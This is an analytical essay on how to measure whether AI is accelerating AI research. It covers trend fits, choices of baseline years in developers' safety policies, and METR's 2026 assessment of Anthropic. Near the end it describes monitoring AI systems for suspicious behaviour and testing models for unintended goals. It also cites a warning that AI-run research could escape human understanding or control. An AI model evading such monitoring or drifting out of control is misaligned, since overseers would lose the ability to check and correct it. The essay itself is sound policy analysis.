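Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways to check whether the choice of models mattered. The first used only models that set a record on release. The second used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set records. The third assigned each calendar day the best score achieved so far. The fourth estimated daily scores by drawing a straight line from each record to the next, which prevents a faster release schedule from looking like faster progress.

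Epoch AI then judged the curves by how well they predicted scores they had not been fitted to. It used expanding-window validation, fitting each curve to the early models' scores, predicting the scores of all the later models, then adding the next model to the early group and repeating. A curve that bends to match noise in old scores will usually miss new ones, so this made Epoch AI less likely to choose a curve with a false break. It measured the errors for predictions over several lengths of time, and had chosen predictions up to six months ahead as its main test before comparing the curves.

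The reasoning split predicted best on ECI, time horizons and mathematics, and the broad conclusions were the same for all four ways of preparing the data. Several of the accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine how fast progress is growing. It checked how stable the rankings were by removing single models or blocks of days and seeing whether another curve took first place. It described this as an approximate check, not a formal test.

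The study is good evidence that a single straight line is wrong for these three measures, but weaker evidence that the pace changed abruptly. The reasoning split had an advantage over the other curves because Epoch AI labelled which models were reasoning models, a distinction people drew after seeing how well those models performed. The three measures are also not independent, since all of them draw heavily on programming and mathematics, and the validation used many overlapping parts of one history that contains only one acceleration.

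WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Models on this benchmark get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggested that developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. Programming and mathematics are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Acceleration may therefore be smaller in work that is hard to check, which would be a problem for a rule that relies on a general index.

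The WeirdML result is also less certain than the others. The data include only about a year of models released before reasoning models arrived. The validation used predictions only for dates after January 2025, when the first reasoning models were already out, so it did not test whether a line fitted to older models would have missed a jump.

### Where the time-horizon trend breaks

For time horizons, analysts disagree about the size and type of the change. Kwa and colleagues based their first estimate of a faster trend on six models. Epoch AI later fitted a kink, as it had done for ECI, and found a 40% acceleration in October 2024. After METR added longer tasks in early 2026, the post *METR Time Horizons* put the doubling time since 2024 at about three and a half months, half the original seven months.

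Like Popst, the post predicted that the faster pace would be temporary. It forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a large share of developers' computing power. If time horizons doubled every three and a half months for two years and then went back to doubling every seven, they would stay about ten times longer than the old trend implied. An analyst testing during those two years would find a change in slope, but one looking at the record years later would find a level shift equal to two years of progress at the old pace.

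Readers of the post thought the slowdown might already be visible in the 80% time horizon. One saw it flatten after GPT-4, rise rapidly as developers expanded reinforcement learning, and return to its earlier slope after OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. The 50% time horizon showed no slowdown. The two measures had previously risen together, so some readers suspected that noise had inflated the latest 50% figures.

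The measured pace has since continued. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November 2026. This is evidence against a return to the old pace in 2026, but not against a return in 2027.

Errors in the human completion times probably don't explain the trend either. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend with allowances for failed human attempts and for tasks that few people had tried. Counting the failed attempts made time horizons 28% to 47% longer, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

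The tasks may have exaggerated the acceleration in 2024. In METR data that Epoch AI republished, the longest time horizon rose from about 9 minutes to 39 minutes between November 2023 and December 2024. Most of that increase is in the flat stretch of Nguyen and Fithian's difficulty curve, so a small gain in ability could have produced it. But the best models had passed that range by the end of 2024, and their time horizons have kept doubling about twice as fast as before, so the tasks can't account for the whole change.

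## Which years should count as normal

Time horizons have doubled about twice as fast since 2024 as they did before, so a rule that measures acceleration has to specify which pace is normal. The baseline can be the early years, the recent years or an average of both, and each choice gives a different result for the same model.

### One tenfold year against six baselines

A doubling time of d months multiplies the time horizon each year by:

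yearly growth = 2^(12/d)

If the longest time horizon grows tenfold in a year, it doubles 3.3 times. The table compares that year with six estimates of the normal pace, all from METR data. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gives the two estimates in days. *METR Time Horizons* gives the two for models released in 2025 alone and in 2024–25.

| Baseline period | Doubling time | Expected growth in a year | Years of progress in a tenfold year |
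|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3-fold | 1.9 |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold | 1.7 |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5-fold | 1.2 |
| 2024 and 2025 | 4 months | 8-fold | 1.1 |
| METR's estimate of November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold | 1.0 |
| 2025 | 3 months | 16-fold | 0.8 |

Tenfold growth in a year is three times what the long series implies, matches the November 2026 estimate exactly, and is slower than growth in 2025. The long series gives the slowest baseline, 3.3-fold growth a year. Two years at that pace compound to 10.8-fold, so a rule that applied at twice the normal pace would narrowly exclude a tenfold year even with that baseline.

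Estimates of a year's progress can also change after the year ends. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt thought progress that year had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate. A few months later, METR had more models and longer tasks, and the estimate for 2025 was more than twice the historical rate. A rule therefore has to specify the version of the data as well as the years.

When METR published its first results, the choice of years seemed to matter little. Kwa and colleagues found that growth from 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of growth since 2019 when they left out their shortest tasks, so a rule written that spring could reasonably have used either period. Within a year, the growth rates for the long and recent periods differed by a factor of about two.

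The long series also combines different kinds of task. Most of METR's tasks take people at least a minute and are too hard for models released before 2023. To measure those models, Kwa and colleagues added 66 tasks that take between 1 and 30 seconds, such as choosing which of four files is most likely to contain a password. The early part of the seven-month trend therefore depends heavily on how quickly models improved at these very short tasks.

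A baseline of 2024 alone has a different flaw. The best time horizons that year were mostly in the flat stretch of Nguyen and Fithian's difficulty curve, which may have exaggerated the pace of progress. If so, a rule that treats 2024 as normal sets the bar for later years too high.

### METR's November 2026 estimate

The latest figure, a doubling every 3.6 months, comes from Kinniment and colleagues, who applied METR's usual method to publicly available models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they added tasks they estimated would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended work.

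The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks that a computer can check. Claude Opus 4.5, which came out a year earlier, had a time horizon of about five hours, but that figure was very uncertain and came from an easier set of tasks, so the two shouldn't be used to calculate a pace. Doing so would give 2.4 doublings, or one about every five months, which is much slower than METR's estimate. A fair comparison needs the old and new models' results on the same tasks, but according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR sometimes skips a model entirely.

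How long people take is also less certain for long tasks. METR relied on expert estimates for 29% of the 228 tasks in its previous set, often because too few people had finished them. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change time horizons by a factor of 2.3. If this error affected only the horizons at the end of a one-year period, a measured doubling time of 3.6 months could actually be anywhere from 2.6 to 5.6 months.

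The pace may also apply only to work that a computer can check, which is what METR's time horizons measure. Kinniment and colleagues asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In another test, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, but nobody has a long record of those results, so a regulator has no past pace to compare new results with.

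### Anthropic's changing baseline

In February 2026, Anthropic's policy set its threshold at AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This implied that the baseline was the average pace over those years. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so the baseline had to be the whole industry's progress. It was still unclear what had to double until April, when Anthropic specified that it meant progress in overall capabilities, not researchers' productivity.

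By July, Anthropic had removed the years. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets the threshold at progress that is, or will soon be, twice as fast as both "the rate we'd expect" and "the fastest rate of extended progress we've observed" without significant AI contributions to research. A footnote defines extended progress as lasting at least three model generations. Cotra, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, paraphrases the baseline as "the fastest sustained rate before AI was contributing much". This is easier to read but leaves out the expected rate and the three-generation minimum.

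Replacing the average with the fastest past pace raises the threshold. If the average is a doubling of time horizons every seven months, twice that pace is a doubling every 3.5 months. The industry had already reached that pace in 2024 and 2025, when AI did little of the research. Under the February wording, Anthropic would have had to rely on the separate question of cause to keep the threshold from applying. If the fastest past pace is the four-month doubling of 2024–25, the threshold becomes a doubling every two months, or 64-fold growth in a year.

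Anthropic explained the July revision with a different case. Suppose AI speeds up research while easy discoveries run out, so that overall progress stays constant or slows. Progress could then be twice as fast as it would have been without AI, yet no faster than before. Anthropic did not want the threshold to apply in that case, because the trend might continue without accelerating. Requiring progress to exceed both the past pace and the expected pace excludes this case. But any past baseline would exclude it, including the old average, so the explanation does not justify using the fastest period as the baseline.

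Using the fastest period also makes the threshold sensitive to noise. Suppose a developer always improves by 15 points a year on a capability index and releases a model every three months, and its scores are typically 2 points off the trend. Its record contains five separate runs of three models. By chance alone, the pace in the fastest run will be about 22 points a year on average. The threshold would then be about 43 points a year rather than 30, which is twice the true pace.

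Requiring three generations prevents this only if each generation is long enough. Anthropic released Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 within five months. If each release counts as a generation, the fastest extended pace could be based on less than half a year of data. If only whole-number versions count, such as Claude 2, 3 and 4, three generations take about two years.

Nor does the policy define "significant" AI contributions, so it is unclear when the baseline period ends. The public ECI scores of Anthropic's models show how much this matters:

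| Baseline for Anthropic's models | Pace, points a year | Twice that pace |
|---|---|---|
| Line through its records, July 2023 to September 2025 | 12.5 | 25 |
| Fastest stretch before October 2025 (June 2024 to February 2025) | 17 | 34 |
| Fastest stretch if AI contributions were not yet significant by June 2026 | 22 | 44 |

The last two rows differ only in the date at which AI began to contribute significantly. Popst's estimate that coding tools started to make a real difference around October 2025 would support the second row. Someone who thinks AI's help remained minor until mid-2026 would choose the third row, and so count the year of Anthropic's suspected acceleration as normal.

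Staff surveys are weak evidence for settling the date. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, it thought the company's survey on how staff used AI provided little evidence about the risk from automated research. METR criticized the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It also noted that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

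"The rate we'd expect" could mean the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, or the rate it actually forecasts. Under the second meaning, a company that correctly predicts a great acceleration will never exceed its own expectation. The first meaning fits the July explanation better, but it requires estimating a rate nobody can observe.

Anthropic also interprets these terms, through its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy. That officer and the chief executive propose changes to the wording, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. External reviewers can disagree publicly, but they have no role under the policy in choosing the baseline period.

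### OpenAI's 2024 and Google DeepMind's history

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses 2024 as the baseline for AI self-improvement, one of three areas it tracks because they could create severe risks. Self-improvement reaches the highest threshold, called Critical, if AI causes a generation's worth of improvement "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", sustainably for several months. OpenAI's example is a step like the one from o1 to o3 taking only four weeks. An AI agent that surpasses human research scientists would also meet the threshold, and that criterion requires no baseline.

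This rule specifies which year counts as normal, but a LessWrong post, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, points out that OpenAI doesn't define "several months" or a generational improvement. OpenAI also gives no way to compare one release with another. Even the example depends on which o1 release is counted. OpenAI released o1 in December 2024 and o3 about 19 weeks later, in April 2025, and a fifth of that time is close to four weeks. But it had released a preview of o1 in September 2024, 31 weeks before o3, and a fifth of that is more than six weeks.

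Choosing 2024 creates a larger problem, because progress that year was very uneven. On the public ECI, OpenAI's pace rose from about 2 points a year to 37 after August, with the arrival of reasoning models. A threshold of five times the earlier pace would be 10 points a year, which is slower than the industry's ordinary progress now, while five times the later pace would be 185. OpenAI's average pace over the whole year was about 14 points, which gives a threshold of around 70.

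A rule that multiplies the baseline by five also multiplies any error in it by five. On the logarithmic scale of time horizons, this has a huge effect on the growth required:

| Policy | Baseline used here | Pace required | Growth in a year at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Doubling every 7 months | Twice as fast | 11-fold |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Doubling every 4 months | Twice as fast | 64-fold |
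| OpenAI, April 2025 | Doubling every 185 days (2024 alone) | Five times as fast | About 930-fold |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Doubling every 4 months (2024–25) | Five times as fast | About 33,000-fold |

None of these policies requires anyone to use time horizons. The conversion only shows how far apart the thresholds are. OpenAI's threshold is also for its most serious category of risk, so a higher bar makes sense. But a regulator could not apply it for long using existing tests. At 930-fold a year, time horizons would grow in six months from 27 hours to about 800 hours, or five months of full-time work.

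eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* described OpenAI in August 2026 as preparing another version of the framework. The company now has a reason to reconsider the year as well as the multiple. In April 2025, 2024 was the latest full year, and hardly anyone had yet measured how unusual it was.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework compares AI progress with "historical rates". This is the least specific of the three baselines, since the phrase could cover any of the periods in the first table. An evaluator would have to choose the years, the measure and the size of the acceleration, possibly after seeing the new model's results. The vagueness lets the company drop a period that later proves unrepresentative. That flexibility is useful for an internal warning, but a company could not know in advance whether it was complying with a law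 worded that way.

### What a baseline period needs

A baseline period needs enough data to show the pace reliably. It should end before the effect in question begins, and conditions during it should be similar to conditions now.

The first requirement favors long periods. The table shows typical 95% ranges for a developer with a true pace of 15 points a year, a release every three months and independent scores that are typically 2 points off the trend.

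| Length of baseline period | Models | Estimate of twice the normal pace |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 5 | 14 to 46 points a year |
| Two years | 9 | 25 to 35 points a year |
| Four years | 17 | 28 to 32 points a year |

The correct threshold is 30 points a year in each case. With one year of data, the estimated threshold could be below the developer's normal pace or more than three times it. The error is larger for a rule that requires five times the normal pace. Its estimates range from 35 to 115 points a year, when the correct threshold is 75.

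Combining several developers' records makes a short period more useful. If five companies improve at the same pace, fitting parallel lines to one year of their models estimates that pace nearly as well as two years of one company's data. The lines can start at different heights, so a company that trails the others does not distort the result. In practice, the gain is smaller because companies copy one another's methods and their models take many of the same tests, so their errors are partly shared.

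The second requirement favors older data. To detect acceleration caused by AI, a regulator should leave out any years in which AI had already sped up the research. Otherwise the speedup raises the baseline, and later progress looks more ordinary than it is. A regulator who is unsure when the speedup began can end the baseline period early, but will then have fewer models to base it on.

The third requirement favors recent data. Computing power is the easiest condition to compare between periods. Kwa and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used in AI training doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, or more than elevenfold a year. According to *METR Time Horizons*, it later grew three- to fourfold a year. Developers were adding computing power much faster in the earlier period, so progress then would be a poor guide to what they can achieve now without AI's help. A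 regulator can partly correct for this by comparing gains per doubling of computing power, but has no similar correction for a change in research methods.

### Why 2024 makes the requirements conflict

Suppose that in late 2026 a regulator wants to know whether AI is speeding up a developer's research. The years before September 2024 meet the first two requirements, because they provide several years of data and AI contributed little to research then. But they fail the third, because developers had not yet released reasoning models.

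The twelve months from September 2024 meet the second and third requirements reasonably well. Developers were already training reasoning models, and coding agents had not yet made much difference. But one year is too short to measure a single developer's pace reliably. Extending the period to late 2026 would provide enough data, but it would also include the year when AI's help may have become important.

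A rule that applies at twice the normal pace may or may not cover a developer, depending on which years count as normal. Epoch AI's search for a break in the trend found a pace of 8.3 points a year on the public ECI before April 2024. A developer that improves by 20 points a year would be moving 2.4 times as fast as that, so the rule would cover it. Reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year, and with that baseline the same developer would be moving only 1.4 times as fast as normal, so the rule would not cover it.

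Including the most recent year changes the baseline more for one company than for the whole industry. The public frontier has improved by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, so a regulator who uses the frontier can include 2026 without changing the baseline much. Anthropic's models improved by about 13 points a year between June 2024 and September 2025. Extending that period to June 2026 raises the average to about 16 points a year and the threshold for a doubling from 27 to 33.

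The right baseline depends on the rule's purpose. If the rule is meant to give society time to adapt, the older baseline makes more sense, because people and governments had to adjust to faster progress after 2024 whether it came from reasoning models or from automated research. If the rule is meant to detect research done by AI, the older baseline will give a false alarm for almost every developer that uses reasoning models. The year from September 2024 is better in that case, provided the regulator combines several developers' records and publishes the uncertainty.

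That year may still be a poor guide to normal progress, because reinforcement learning may have made AI unusually easy to improve. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that some of the recent speed-up came from AI becoming easier to improve, not from more research effort. *METR Time Horizons* similarly describes the progress of 2024 and 2025 as almost free, because capability growth sped up while growth in spending on computing power did not. If that advantage fades, progress without AI's help should fall below 14 points a year. A developer could then use AI to make up the difference and appear to be progressing normally.

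No past period shows how fast developers would improve their models today without AI's help. The first reading of Anthropic's "rate we'd expect" therefore uses an estimate based on current conditions. Unlike a rate taken from a fixed set of years, this estimate could account for a new training method or a sudden increase in computing power. But the developer has most of the information needed to make the estimate, and an interest in making it high. Outsiders could check it only if the developer published it before the new model's results, along with the developer's spending on computing power, staff and reinforcement learning.

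## A real case: measuring acceleration at Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let METR examine the kind of internal data that outsiders would need to check such an estimate. METR published its assessment on November 5 and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The threshold in Anthropic's policy is also a doubling, so a small measurement error could change whether Anthropic appears to have reached it.

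### Eleven weeks at the company

METR's team worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team amounted to about two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff. Anthropic gave the team benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and headcount, data on how its staff used AI, and forecasts for a future model. The team relied on this material and the interviews, and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

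METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use Claude models for free, mostly to analyze the data. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined its offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in the future if it criticized a company's redactions.

Anthropic controlled what METR could examine and publish. Midway through, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. It had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

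### The slope ratio on AECI

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the baseline period. dprkay gives the later pace on METR's chart as 29 points a year, which implies an earlier pace of about 15. A year of progress at the later pace would therefore have taken about 1.9 years at the earlier one. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's comparison that the past year's progress on benchmarks matched that of the two years before it.

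The 95% interval for the slope ratio is 1.5 to 2.8. The earlier pace was 15 points a year, so the later pace could be from about 23 to 43. The interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and leaves out the choice of models and the assumptions behind the index.

One of those assumptions concerns how the difficulty of tasks varies within a benchmark. If all the tasks are about equally hard, a small gain in ability is enough to raise a model's score from 50% to 70%, but the same rise takes a much larger gain if the tasks range from easy to very hard. Changing this assumption stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others, which changes the slopes. METR's estimates under different assumptions ranged from 1.1, which would mean Anthropic has hardly accelerated, to 2.9, which would mean it has almost tripled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*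 reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

METR's headline figure of about two is therefore a judgment rather than the output of a formula. Most of the team agreed on it after weighing the benchmark scores and the redacted evidence. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

METR pointed out that the baseline period may also have been unusually slow. On the public ECI, Anthropic's models improved by about 17 points a year from June 2024 to February 2025 and by 9 a year over the next seven months. METR's baseline averages the two. If AECI followed the same pattern, comparing against the faster period alone would reduce the ratio from 1.9 to roughly 1.5. Anthropic's policy uses the fastest extended progress as a baseline, so the lower ratio may be closer to what the policy requires.

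METR also limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks, meaning those that a computer program or language model can grade. It thought the acceleration might not extend to messier work. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which weakens the evidence for the later slope.

### Adding other developers' models

When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. It gave two possible readings of the gap.

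The first is that Anthropic's figures understated its earlier progress. If so, the company was improving faster before October 2025 than AECI shows, and the later acceleration was smaller than 1.9.

The second is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. An index estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the results of every model in the data. If rivals have trained toward a difficult benchmark, their high scores make it look easier than it is, and doing well on it raises the index scores of Anthropic's models less than it should. In that case 1.4 would be too low.

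The two readings predict different results on new tests that no developer could have trained for. If Anthropic's recent models did better against their rivals on those tests than on the familiar ones, the second reading would look more likely. Until someone makes that comparison, the choice between 1.4 and 1.9 depends on an opinion about how companies train their models.

### Adding unreleased models

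The increase from Anthropic's own estimate of about 1.7 to METR's 1.9 depends on the newest internal models, which outsiders cannot test. The argument against a one-time jump at Claude Mythos Preview also depends on those models.

But the unreleased models add less information than you would expect from their number. Dprkay noticed that two of them, labeled "Model 2" and "Model 3 Early" on METR's chart, have the same dates as public models and score within 1.7 points of them. At 29 points a year, 1.7 points is about three weeks of progress. Dprkay took each unreleased model and its public match to be two versions of the same underlying model. If so, any error in one score probably affects the other, and the pair is closer to one data point than two.

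An analyst must also date old and new models in the same way. Suppose a developer's latest model scores 24 points more than one released twelve months earlier. If employees had the latest model two months before its release, and the analyst uses that earlier date for the latest model only, the measured pace rises from 24 to 29 points a year. This would raise the slope ratio by 20% without any change in the models. METR's use of the day when most employees got access avoids the problem only if it applies to old and new models alike.

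### A jump followed by a faster pace

METR's main analysis attributes all of the extra progress to a change in slope. Dprkay thought this framing was too strong and redrew the chart in several ways.

One version leaves out the smaller Sonnet models and allows both a level shift and a change of slope at Mythos Preview. The faster pace is then 1.63 times the old one. In another, the faster pace begins ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview became available, because researchers need time to learn to use a new model and to train its successors. This raises the ratio to 1.69.

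A rough calculation shows why a jump lowers the ratio. Models improving at 1.9 times the old pace of 15 points a year would be about 14 points above the old trend line after a year. Anthropic had measured Mythos Preview at 5.8 points above that line. If that was a one-time gain, a faster pace has to account for only the other 8 points, which requires a slope ratio of about 1.5.

Whether to allow a jump depends partly on what happened to Anthropic's training compute. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Dprkay first took this as METR's reason for leaving out a jump, then realized it might apply only to the change in slope. Mythos Preview was so much better than Opus 4.7, released nine days later, that dprkay found it hard not to assume a jump. Alternatively, Mythos Preview may have had the normal amount of compute for its date and Opus 4.7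 much less. Anthropic's compute records would show which is true, but they are not public.

Dprkay also fitted a line to recent models outside the Mythos family and found that they were improving by 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. The two lines cannot both continue for long, because the smaller models would soon overtake the larger ones. Anthropic may be using Mythos models to train the others, which would let them catch up quickly for a while. If so, part of the recent pace is temporary.

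Dprkay thinks METR is right about the current pace, but that this pace is recent and the ratio was closer to 1.5 for much of 2026. The error bars are wide enough for other explanations, including a single straight line with noise that happens to match what people expected. However, Mowshowitz notes that the result surprised METR's staff, and that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

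The table collects the slope ratios for Anthropic's progress since late 2025.

| Analysis | Slope ratio | Position relative to two |
|---|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of AECI | 1.9 | Just below |
| 95% interval for that analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 | On both sides |
| METR's alternative assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 | On both sides |
| METR's analysis with all developers' models | 1.4 | Below |
| Anthropic's estimate without the newest internal models | About 1.7 | Below |
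| dprkay's jump at Mythos Preview and faster pace | 1.63 | Below |
| dprkay's version with a ten-week delay | 1.69 | Below |

All the single estimates in the table are below two. METR's overall judgment is slightly higher, at about two, because it also reflects evidence that Anthropic redacted.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, but called this figure substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Anthropic had reached a similar conclusion in its August risk report. It was fairly confident that AI had not caused the 2025 speed-up, but believed its models were a key factor in sustaining the faster pace.

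METR was more certain about training compute. Steady growth in compute supports a steady pace of progress, so compute can explain an acceleration only if its own growth speeds up. METR saw Anthropic's training compute figures, which are not public, and said confidently that faster compute growth was not the cause.

This rules out less than it might seem to. Training a model takes computing power, but so do the experiments that researchers run beforehand, and METR's statement covers only training. Tadepalli reached the lower estimate of AI's share, under half, with a formula that Greenblatt had proposed:

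software progress is proportional to (labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI multiplies researchers' effective labor by some factor and the company expands its research compute by the same factor, labor accounts for 55% of the combined effect. AI would then account for 55% of METR's 80%, or about 44% of the acceleration.

The researchers METR interviewed gave several explanations. One said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Dprkay counted two mentions of hiring among the eleven researchers METR quotes and guessed that the number of capability researchers was growing by 50% to 100% a year. A third researcher favored a factor other than AI, which Anthropic redacted. Nostalgebraist suggested a late expansion of reinforcement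 learning, which would also be a factor other than AI, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether it is the factor Anthropic redacted.

The twelvefold speed-up that staff reported for their own work came from informal emoji polls on Slack, the company's chat system. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for computing power to run it, and ten quick experiments can all fail.

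The attribution also affects how people use the headline figure. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI is making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. This matches AI supplying 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is 1.74. With the same share, an overall ratio of 1.3 would give 1.2, and a ratio of 3 would give 2.4. Largely because of METR's results, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts for AI that can replace all of a company's human researchers to 2027. Those forecasts depend on the product of two uncertain numbers.

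Anthropic's policy requires only that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of a doubling in the pace of progress. METR's 80% would easily meet that condition, and Tadepalli's figure of under half probably would too. A stricter rule could require AI alone to double the pace, and a factor of 1.7 would not be enough.

### What the public cannot check

METR listed the kinds of evidence it saw but could not describe, including important measurements taken partway through the research process, estimates of progress in algorithms, an analysis of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models. Cotra points out that METR also could not publish its reasons for giving AI most of the credit.

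The redacted evidence might not settle the matter. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to read it. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI. Mowshowitz thinks METR is hinting that the full evidence is stronger than what it could publish. He thinks Congress should demand to see it.

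Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could accelerate other developers. Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it, and said the public had to rely on its judgment more than was ideal.

The concern about helping competitors is reasonable, since a detailed account of which methods worked would be useful to them. It applies less clearly to figures that describe only the pace of progress or the growth of computing power, which a regulator would need to repeat METR's calculation.

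### From "less than two" to a threshold met

The dispute over Anthropic's threshold began with the company's August 2026 Risk Report. The report came out on August 14 and covers the period ending July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its progress by less than a factor of two.

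The private version was more ambiguous. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. From the numbers in this version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators (measures that change before benchmark scores do) implied an acceleration of 1.97.

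Readers of the public version could not tell whether "less than two" meant 1.2 or 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative and said the public report understated the acceleration overall. METR agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed it. METR therefore disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how the company had presented a borderline judgment.

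Zinner traced a quick change in Anthropic's position after this through the documents for its planned share sale. On October 26, the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, it added that this had happened before, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment and its review three days later.

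On November 6, Cotra concluded from METR's assessment and the text of the policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but had not taken part in the project or seen the unredacted version. She argued that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason they were still doing so.

The second step is stronger, because the policy requires only a plausible and substantial contribution from AI. In the first step, Cotra treats "about twice" as at least twice, although METR measured a ratio of 1.9. She also assumes that METR's baseline matches the policy's. She says the comparison is with the previous twelve months, but METR's baseline covers nineteen months, and the policy calls for the fastest extended progress before AI contributed significantly. Her conclusion may still be right, since METR's range extends well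 above two, but the public figures do not establish it.

The policy also requires that continuing the trend seem likely to bring even more acceleration. METR found no clear bottleneck that would prevent this over the next year, but Dprkay thought the cost of running AI might be one. By mid-August, a heavy user among OpenAI's researchers was consuming $7,500 worth of AI output a day, twice as much as five weeks earlier. Even if the true cost is a tenth of that, only a few more doublings would be affordable.

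Anthropic's next statements seemed to contradict each other. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, it judged that the model had not met the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain. In a filing on November 10, it told investors that the company had met the threshold. It based this claim on its expectations for its next models and its overall rate of progress, and explicitly stated that the claim was not based on observations of current models.

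Both statements can be true because a company can meet the threshold in either of two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, and Anthropic did not think Mythos 5.2 was close to that. The other is to observe or expect a doubling in the pace of progress across models. If the pace is 1.9 times the baseline and rising, a company can be confident that it will reach twice the baseline without knowing whether it already has.

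Allowing for expectations also helps reduce the delay in detecting a faster trend. A rule based only on benchmark scores will always be late, because by the time the scores show the trend, the company has finished the research that produced it and may be using the resulting models to build the next ones.

However, a forecast is harder to check than a measurement. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR had seen some of Anthropic's forecasts but could not publish them. Anthropic had little reason to exaggerate, because admitting that it had met a safety threshold brings extra duties and scrutiny. But a company that wanted to avoid these could forecast less acceleration, and outsiders would find that forecast no easier to challenge.

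### What meeting the threshold requires

The main consequence is closer monitoring of Anthropic's own research. The policy describes a state called "eyes on everything", in which the company records all critical AI development work and uses AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behavior, by AI systems as well as employees. Anthropic told investors that without this monitoring, it could lose track of processes that AI increasingly runs, until no person or group could understand or control them.

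The policy also commits the company to ambitious security research and to systematic tests of whether its models have goals or behavior their developers did not intend. These tests include examining the models' internal workings and trying to provoke bad behavior. Anthropic also aims for its own testers to find more ways around its safeguards than all the outside participants in its established reward programs combined. The company has to describe its progress in its risk reports and submit those reports to external review.

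None of these measures requires Anthropic to slow down its research. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. On November 10 the company was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied, and promised further reports.

### Why the measurement could not settle a line at two

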